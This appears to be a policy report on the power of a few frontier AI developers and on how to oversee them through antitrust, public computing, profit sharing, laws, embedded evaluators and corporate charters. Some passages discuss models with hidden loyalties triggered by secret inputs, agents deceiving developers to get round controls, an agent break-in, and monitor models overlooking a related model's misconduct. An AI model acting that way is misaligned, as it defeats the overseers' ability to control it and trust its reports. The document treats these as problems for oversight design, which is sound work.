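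OpenAI said it needed no antitrust exemption for its safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. It could still want legal protection for a coordinated slowdown, because sharing test methods is legally much safer than agreeing on when to release a model. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 policy statement by the FTC and the Justice Department supports sharing technical information about cyber threats. The statement doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate their pace of development or release dates.

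Competition officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations have doubted that developers need an exemption. Ferguson compared the request to "moat digging", because an exemption combined with new regulation could protect the leading developers from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any leading laboratory that had a specific concern. These assurances help with technical cooperation, but a company would take a large risk by relying on them to delay a product jointly with its rivals.

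Companies also lack general guidance on working with competitors, because the federal agencies withdrew theirs in December 2024. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), one reason was that the old guidelines didn't address technologies such as AI. The agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026, but had not issued any when aicentral wrote about this. One research group proposed protecting joint research by firms with less than 25% of the market. If the limit applied to the firms' combined share, it would exclude joint research by OpenAI and Anthropic, which together take more than half of the industry's revenue.

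A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal from them. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* says lawmakers had reportedly added it to a defence act. As described, the bill would protect warnings about danger but not a joint slowdown. Whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection was still an open question in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put it to contributors.

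Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, raises the same conflict, but over who can use a model rather than when it is released. Madhavi Singh argues that the programme could breach Section 1 of the Sherman Act because its partners share sensitive technical information and those outside could fall behind. For example, Google could use the model to secure its browser while makers of other browsers waited for access.

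The claim depends heavily on who chose which companies to exclude. American law generally lets a single company choose its customers, so Anthropic's selection of partners would be easier to defend. An agreement among the partners to keep out their competitors would carry much more legal risk. Singh says it is unclear how the organisers chose the members, so she shows a legal risk but not a violation.

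Singh suggests that the companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The department issued several quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to work together. A letter could limit what Glasswing's partners share and how long their exclusive access lasts. The department could still bring a case later, but the letter would make that less likely. Congress could avoid the conflict over a slowdown by setting the pace itself, since companies don't need to agree with one another to obey a law.

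### Open models and shared computing

A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model from someone who has already downloaded it. If OpenAI had cut off Cursor in November 2026, Cursor could have kept running any open model it had. Its product might have been worse, but Cursor wouldn't have lost it entirely. Open models therefore weaken the first claim, that only a few firms can supply strong AI, and give customers something to bargain with.

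Customers still mostly choose closed models. Research cited by Brookings puts their share at about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, even though open models are often cheaper and increasingly comparable in performance. One reason is that developers build their software around one supplier's interface. When OpenAI changed how outside programs reached GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications needed expensive changes. Brookings recommends common standards and the right to move data between services. Marciniak adds that this right is of little use if no other service can read the data.

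In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), the computer scientist Andy Konwinski proposed a better-funded alternative, a research commons in which scientists from many institutions would share large computing facilities and advanced models. His immediate example was a policy that let Anthropic quietly weaken its product's answers when users seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski complained that the company had assumed it was entitled to make that decision at all.

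Konwinski admits that even a well-funded commons couldn't match the largest laboratories' budgets. At 2025 rental prices, a commons with $1 billion a year could rent the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips, roughly 6% of what OpenAI used. That probably wouldn't be enough to lead the industry, but it would let researchers test the developers' claims and improve open models. Marciniak makes a similar case for public computing, arguing that independent researchers shouldn't have to rely on the companies they are evaluating.

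Goldstein and Salib are sceptical of a government laboratory that only tries to build the best model. It would compete with everyone else for scarce chips and engineers, and might replace private investment instead of adding to it. They would support a public project with a goal that companies are unlikely to pursue. A commons devoted to independent testing would fit that description better than another attempt to build the best model.

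Publishing models also spreads dangerous abilities. Anyone who has the parameters can remove a model's safeguards, and its developer can't recall the copies. In cyber security, defenders already have only a few months' head start over attackers. Konwinski takes this danger seriously but argues that more researchers would find more mistakes, as has happened in medicine and aviation. The comparison supports sharing test results and methods more than it supports publishing everything, because aviation investigators can share the causes of a crash without sharing the technology itself.

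A commons could avoid some of the risk by running a dangerous model on its own computers and letting researchers use it there without downloading it. But someone would have to decide who gets access. A university committee might have different motives from Anthropic's, but it could still exclude people unfairly. Published criteria and an appeals process would make its decisions easier to contest.

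Neither proposal removes the dependence on a few suppliers. An open model may be free to download, but running it for a million customers takes chips that probably come from Nvidia and a data centre that may belong to Amazon. Open models take power from developers, but may pass some of it to the companies that own the hardware. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) makes the related point that profiting from open models still depends on access to capital. A public laboratory would buy from many of the same suppliers.

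### Sharing the proceeds

If a few firms keep most of the capability, governments could still spread the income. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed that AI developers promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. A developer might agree because the promise costs nothing unless it becomes enormously rich. Their illustrative schedule applies higher rates to higher slices of profit, as income tax does. The table applies it to a firm that earns $3 trillion in a world economy of $110 trillion.

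| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this slice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $110 billion | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $990 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,900 billion | $380 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | nothing | nothing |

The firm would pay about $390 billion, or 13% of its profit. Divided equally among everyone alive, that would be a little under $50 each. The money would be far more useful if it went only to the poorest people, but it would not replace wages.

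In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, by contrast, the four companies would owe nothing. Each makes $100 billion, but growth in the world economy would have raised the threshold to $672 billion. Competition would have sent most of the gains to customers and other businesses, which is good for many people but leaves the windfall fund empty. A developer could also owe nothing because it spent all its revenue on more chips and research, even while its power was growing fastest.

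Unlike the windfall clause, a tax doesn't depend on a company's promise. A 30% tax on the $3 trillion profit would raise $900 billion, more than twice what the clause would raise. In the 2045 scenario, however, the same tax on all four companies would raise only $120 billion, so a government would have to tax the wider economy, including the firms and investors who gained from cheap AI. The windfall clause aims to help people worldwide, but with taxes, countries without a large developer might still collect little, since companies can often report their profits elsewhere.

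A government could instead own shares. A 10% stake in a developer worth $1.25 trillion, the valuation OpenAI was seeking in November 2026, would be worth $125 billion. Officials might hesitate to pass a new safety rule that would cut the company's value by a fifth, because the government would lose $25 billion on paper. Sharma opposes government stakes for other reasons, fearing that they would inflate the AI bubble and protect investors from the consequences of bad bets. A fund with small stakes in many companies would have less reason to protect any one of them, but also less influence over each.

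Collective bargaining would help people get paid for what they contribute to AI. Vincent and colleagues point out that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero even when it was expensive to produce. They propose that journalists, researchers and other producers form organisations to negotiate with AI companies. If 1,000 newspapers cover much the same events, a developer loses very little by doing without one of them, so each can demand almost nothing alone. If access to all 1,000 is worth $100 million, an organisation that can withhold them all could ask for a substantial part of that.

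Competition law is an obstacle here too, since newspapers that jointly set a price may look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to state clearly when such bargaining is legal. The producers would also have to stop developers from obtaining the same material without permission. The producers' leverage could shrink if Goldstein and Salib are right that AI now improves mainly through practice on set problems. Leverage would probably last longest for producers of new information, such as reporting on events after a model's training.

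Bargaining can win workers control over how AI is used, as well as money. Marciniak cites the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement, which bars film and television companies from requiring writers to use AI and from using AI-written text to reduce writers' pay or credit. The writers won these terms by striking, so the agreement is good evidence about workers whom employers still need, but much weaker evidence about those whom AI can replace. Vincent and colleagues hope that control over information could provide similar leverage, with contracts that limit how developers use the information and require them to report on that use.

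### Income without a say

Receiving money from an AI company doesn't give a person the power to stop it from selling a surveillance system or withholding a medical tool. Workers have some bargaining power because they can stop working, but someone who receives a windfall payment has nothing comparable to withhold and may be afraid to criticise whoever controls the payments. Recipients can use the money to organise, hire lawyers or support a candidate, but the company's owners would have far more to spend.

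Owning shares in an AI developer doesn't necessarily give citizens influence over it. The FTC study cites reports that Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. A citizens' fund that owned shares on the same terms could collect dividends but couldn't use them to choose directors. If its shares did carry votes, someone would have to decide how to cast them. If a minister could use those votes to appoint a leading developer's directors, the minister might become more powerful without citizens gaining any influence.

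Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, the governor cut the payment by about half, and a court challenge failed. Two years later, voters elected a governor who had promised to pay the dividend in full. The dividend gave Alaskans a reason to care who governed the state, but their influence came from their right to vote. A resident of Nairobi who received $50 a year from an American AI company would have no vote over the company or over the government that regulates it.

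## Oversight of the few firms that lead

If competition law, open models and public computing have little effect, the same few firms will stay ahead. Everyone else will then need a way to see what those firms do, somebody with the power to stop them, and a way to evaluate systems that may be more capable than the people evaluating them. Most of the arrangements for this date from 2026, so there is very little evidence yet of how they work in practice, though their texts can be compared.

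### Europe's powers

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Act caps fines on model developers at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's turnover matched its July run rate of $65 billion, its maximum fine would be almost $2 billion.

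The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the Office was questioning developers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews, says the Office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about the summer's break-ins were insufficient. On 24 November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, still reported only questions and no penalties, and civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

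Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. A related problem is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) explains that a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act applies the duties "once" a model is on the market and excludes models used before then solely for research, development and prototyping.

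The paper's more persuasive argument for coverage is that firms usually build unreleased models into internal systems and let those systems act. A firm that does this has put the system into service, and the recital then treats the model inside it as if it were on the market. A developer whose unreleased model handled its payroll would find this argument hard to rebut, but one whose model only designed training experiments could reply that this was research. Automated AI research, however, is the internal use that could extend a firm's lead fastest.

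### State laws in America

California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 place their main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. Each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using its own models internally.

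Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those internal risks every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts. The summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can also make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. California has a similar exemption, according to its legislature's digest of SB 53.

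The New York text defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Nobody died in the Hugging Face break-in. If the damage was also below $1 billion, OpenAI would have had to report a similar event only if its agents had deceived it to get around its controls. The deception would also have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

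Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, gives auditors access to unredacted material and bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer met the Act's requirements and followed its own framework, so a developer that promised little in its framework could pass easily.

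Two new California laws of September 2026 concern AI auditors. SB 813 requires the state to set standards by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars unregistered people from selling audits covered by the law. An early draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.

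| Law | Whom it binds | Trigger | Maximum penalty | Start | Internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Enforced since August 2026 | Disputed |
| California SB 53 | Large developers | Set dates, releases and incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Yes, in confidence |
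| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Set dates, releases and incidents | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 | Yes, in confidence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | The same, plus a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Audits from January 2028 | Yes, in confidence |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want state recognition | An application | Loss of recognition | Standards by January 2028 | No duty on developers |
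| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Selling a covered audit | Removal from the register, referral to prosecutors | January 2029 | No duty on developers |

At Anthropic's July run rate, $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue. The American penalties will therefore deter a leading firm mainly through the publicity of a court case. Under the New York and Illinois texts, only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, and no official can order a firm to stop training or using a model. The European Commission can order a firm to restrict a model in the European market or withdraw it, which could cost the firm far more than a fine.

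### What the firms have agreed to

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. A company must control and monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent committee of its board responsible for the results. The accord names no common auditor or test method, and none of the layers includes public reporting. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed, while Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

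The White House announced the first deadlines two months later, after a meeting on 3 December. The companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of January 2027, they would have minimum internal standards in place and would "aim to" have a board committee review compliance. In early December, none of these deadlines had passed, so it was too soon to tell whether the companies would meet them.

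Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer, have made more progress. Since October, six people from METR have had offices at Anthropic and roughly the same access as the firm's risk staff, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and that METR can publicly object to redactions. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less favorable terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing a risk report's section on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

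In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praised the choice of groups but said that the access falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. It can report what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer described an unrecorded decision and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined, but not what the engineer said.

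METR has six evaluators at Anthropic, a company of about 5,300 people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that so few people can't audit a frontier laboratory, and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. A team that small does limit what METR can certify, but it can still find a serious problem without reading everything, especially if staff tell it where to look.

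### Rules inside a developer

Employees know far more about a developer than any outsider does, so the law can strengthen oversight by protecting those who report problems. The Illinois text bars developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the state. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem, and inform directors every quarter, except any director accused in the report. California also protects whistleblowers, but New York's act has no such provision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

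The Illinois rules protect only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, although the state's general whistleblower law still applies to others. The rules also cover only certain subjects. If a protected employee reports that an executive is secretly training a model to favour him, the report may not qualify unless the training could contribute to mass injury or a billion dollars of damage, or the company has broken the Act. The law also can't compensate the employee for the value their own shares would lose if the report caused the company's stock price to fall sharply.

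Other protections would make secret misuse harder. Staff can sometimes use an unreleased model without the safeguards that customers face, so a developer could apply those safeguards to staff too and grant exceptions only for stated purposes. It could record every use and store the records where the user can't delete them. It could also require two people to approve risky steps, such as switching off monitoring or changing what a model learns to aim for. If two officials each approve 10% of the requests they should refuse, and they judge independently, both will approve 1% of those requests. If a chief executive can dismiss either of them, their judgements are hardly independent, and the rate may be close to 10%.

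Published rules for how a model should behave give outsiders a standard to test it against. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. The constitution, released in January 2026, tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It also says that it doesn't cover some specialised models. Users can check whether a public model follows its rules by making requests it is supposed to refuse, but only people inside the company can check an unreleased model.

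A hidden loyalty is harder to find than a broken rule, because the model may behave perfectly until a secret trigger appears in its input. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10¹⁶ such sequences, and an auditor testing a million a second would need more than 300 years to try them all. An audit for hidden loyalties therefore has to examine the training data, the model's internal workings and the record of who changed what.

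An exercise at Anthropic in 2025 gives some evidence that this access matters. Researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, and the team that could only use the model from outside did not. A real conspirator would hide the evidence more carefully, so the success rate doesn't show how well such audits would work in practice.

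Parts of OpenAI's pilot resemble such an audit. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, and Apollo will check whether training rewarded models for subverting their safeguards. But Apollo is checking whether models work against their developer's intentions. A model with a planted loyalty would be doing what somebody at the developer intended, so an evaluator would also have to ask whose intentions those were and who had approved them.

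### Corporate charters

Directors can stop a project without waiting for a regulator, so it matters who appoints them. Since OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of the company that develops the models. The Foundation held about 26% of the shares at that time, but its power over the board comes from special voting rights. Its safety committee can also require the company to hold back a model. However, nearly the same people sat on both boards when the structure took effect, so the directors were largely supervising themselves.

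OpenAI made commitments about this structure to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, including a promise to notify them of major changes. Its directors therefore can't rewrite the structure without the two officials knowing, which gives the officials some leverage over a company that otherwise answers mainly to its own board. The officials reviewed a reorganisation, but they don't supervise OpenAI's daily use of its models.

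Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people who hold no shares in the company but can elect some of its directors. Anthropic designed it in 2023 so that the trustees would eventually choose a majority of the board. The trustees also choose their own successors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could still change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If the threshold were 85% of votes, for example, holders of just over 15% could block a change. The trust's independence therefore depends partly on who holds the votes, and a public share sale can change who holds them over time.

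OpenAI's history shows how formal power can fail. In November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The employees protected a leader from his board instead of acting as a check on him. A board that had also controlled the computing power, or had explained its reasons to staff, might have done better.

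### A model in use four months before release

Suppose a large developer starts using a new model internally on 1 February 2028 and releases it on 1 June. It sent its latest quarterly summary to the states on 31 January and finished its yearly Illinois audit the same week. In late February, agents running on the model break into another company's servers, but nobody is hurt. The table covers this case as if today's laws and voluntary arrangements still applied.

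| Mechanism | What it would reveal | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Whatever they know | Managers or officials | At any time |
| Embedded evaluators | The model, its test results and records of its use | The evaluators, then the public after redactions | From February, with publication perhaps months later |
| Board committee | What staff and auditors report | Directors | At its meetings |
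| State incident reports | The break-in, if it meets the definition | State officials | Within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or 15 days in California |
| State internal-use summaries | The firm's own assessment of the risks | State officials, in confidence | About 30 April |
| European AI Office | Documents, and the model if the Office tests it | The Office | When it asks, though the firm could dispute its authority until release |
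| Transparency report | Summaries of risk assessments and outside testing | The public | By 1 June |
| Illinois audit | Whether the firm followed its framework | The auditor, then the public in redacted form | Early 2029 |

The public has no legal right to know that the model exists until the day of its release. State officials might wait three months for the firm's own summary, and the audit might come eight months after release. The wait for summaries could be longer, because Illinois also allows "another reasonable schedule" for them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The evaluators would see the most and see it earliest, but they can't order the company to stop, and only its directors clearly could.

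Four months is a long time at the present pace of AI development. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research and development to leading about a quarter of it. The developer in the example might already have used the model to do much of the work on its successor by the time the transparency report appeared. If firms had to tell the state within a week of first using a model internally, the longest official delay would fall from three months to seven days, and they wouldn't have to publish anything.

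### Overseers who depend on the firms

One objection to this oversight is that the overseers rely on the firms for access, money, staff and even the AI they use for checking. By May 2026, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos Preview but still had no access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Only Britain's AISI had tested it directly. The AI Office's new powers should help, but the power to demand access is of limited use without staff who know how to use it, and regulators must hire them from the same small group that developers recruit from.

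METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how oversight depends on AI. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. These figures come from *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813. The credits were worth about four minutes of OpenAI's expected computing spending in 2026. The agents had exchanged so many messages that METR could hardly have investigated without a model. But a model may overlook misconduct by a closely related model, either because the two share a weakness or because it has learned to overlook such misconduct.

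Business ties raise a similar doubt. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is one of Anthropic's evaluators. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators said in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the firms they assess.

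Evaluators' financial dependence on the firms is the easiest kind to reduce. New York and Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their AI laws, and a developer that dislikes a finding can't withhold the fee. A similar levy could pay for evaluators and their computing, with a public body choosing who gets the work. The charge would be trivial for the firms, and evaluators would no longer need gifts from them.

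Overseers can also check two AI reviewers against each other to estimate how many problems both missed. Suppose two models from different developers search the same records. The first finds 40 problems, the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second model found 24 of the first model's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the problems, there are about 50 in total. Together the models found 46, so about four remain. This works only if their mistakes are independent. If both tend to miss the same kinds of problem, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Investigators can test for this by planting problems of several kinds and seeing which ones the models miss.

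An open-weight model would make a useful second reviewer because the firm under investigation can't cut off access to it or change it partway through. It might be several months behind the system it checks, but checking an action often takes less skill than carrying it out. For example, a reviewer can notice a connection to a server in the logs without being able to break into that server. A system that disguises its reasons is harder to check, because each recorded action may look innocent on its own. Nobody has a reliable method for detecting this yet, and an overseer may have to limit what the system can do instead of trying to judge its intentions.

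### Would oversight make the state too powerful?

80,000 Hours raised the other objection, that close supervision of the firms could make officials too powerful. The American government has already punished Anthropic for limiting military uses of Claude. An official who knew about every unreleased model would know which firm to press for access to the best hacking tools. The secrecy that protects the states' reports from thieves also prevents voters from seeing them.

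The objection is weaker against the state laws than against plans for a single national regulator. New York and Illinois can demand information, but they can't tell a developer what a model should do or take possession of it, and they must go to court to collect most penalties. From 2028, New York's office must send the leaders of both parties in the legislature a yearly report on incidents, so the governor's opponents would have some information of their own, though without the companies' names. The Commission can both investigate and fine companies, so in the EU the protection comes from the courts.

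Even without legislation, the state would still be involved. In June, the president ordered a voluntary arrangement under which the government could examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In October, he created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Agreements like these can give a president early knowledge of the strongest models without a legislature limiting how that knowledge is used.

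Spreading oversight among several bodies reduces the danger that any one of them will abuse it. If a state attorney general, a European regulator and an independent evaluator all receive evidence about a model, an official who wants to bury that evidence must persuade all three. But more people then hold sensitive information, and each is another target for thieves. Overseers can reduce that risk by examining the model on the developer's own computers and taking away only their findings.

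Even then, one gap would remain, because the New York and Illinois texts both exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. If a federal agency used a frontier model for surveillance that the law permitted, the developer wouldn't have to assess that use as a catastrophic risk. Only Illinois would protect an employee who reported it, and only if the company had also broken one of the act's other rules. Any check on that kind of use would have to come from Congress, the federal courts or a developer willing to refuse.
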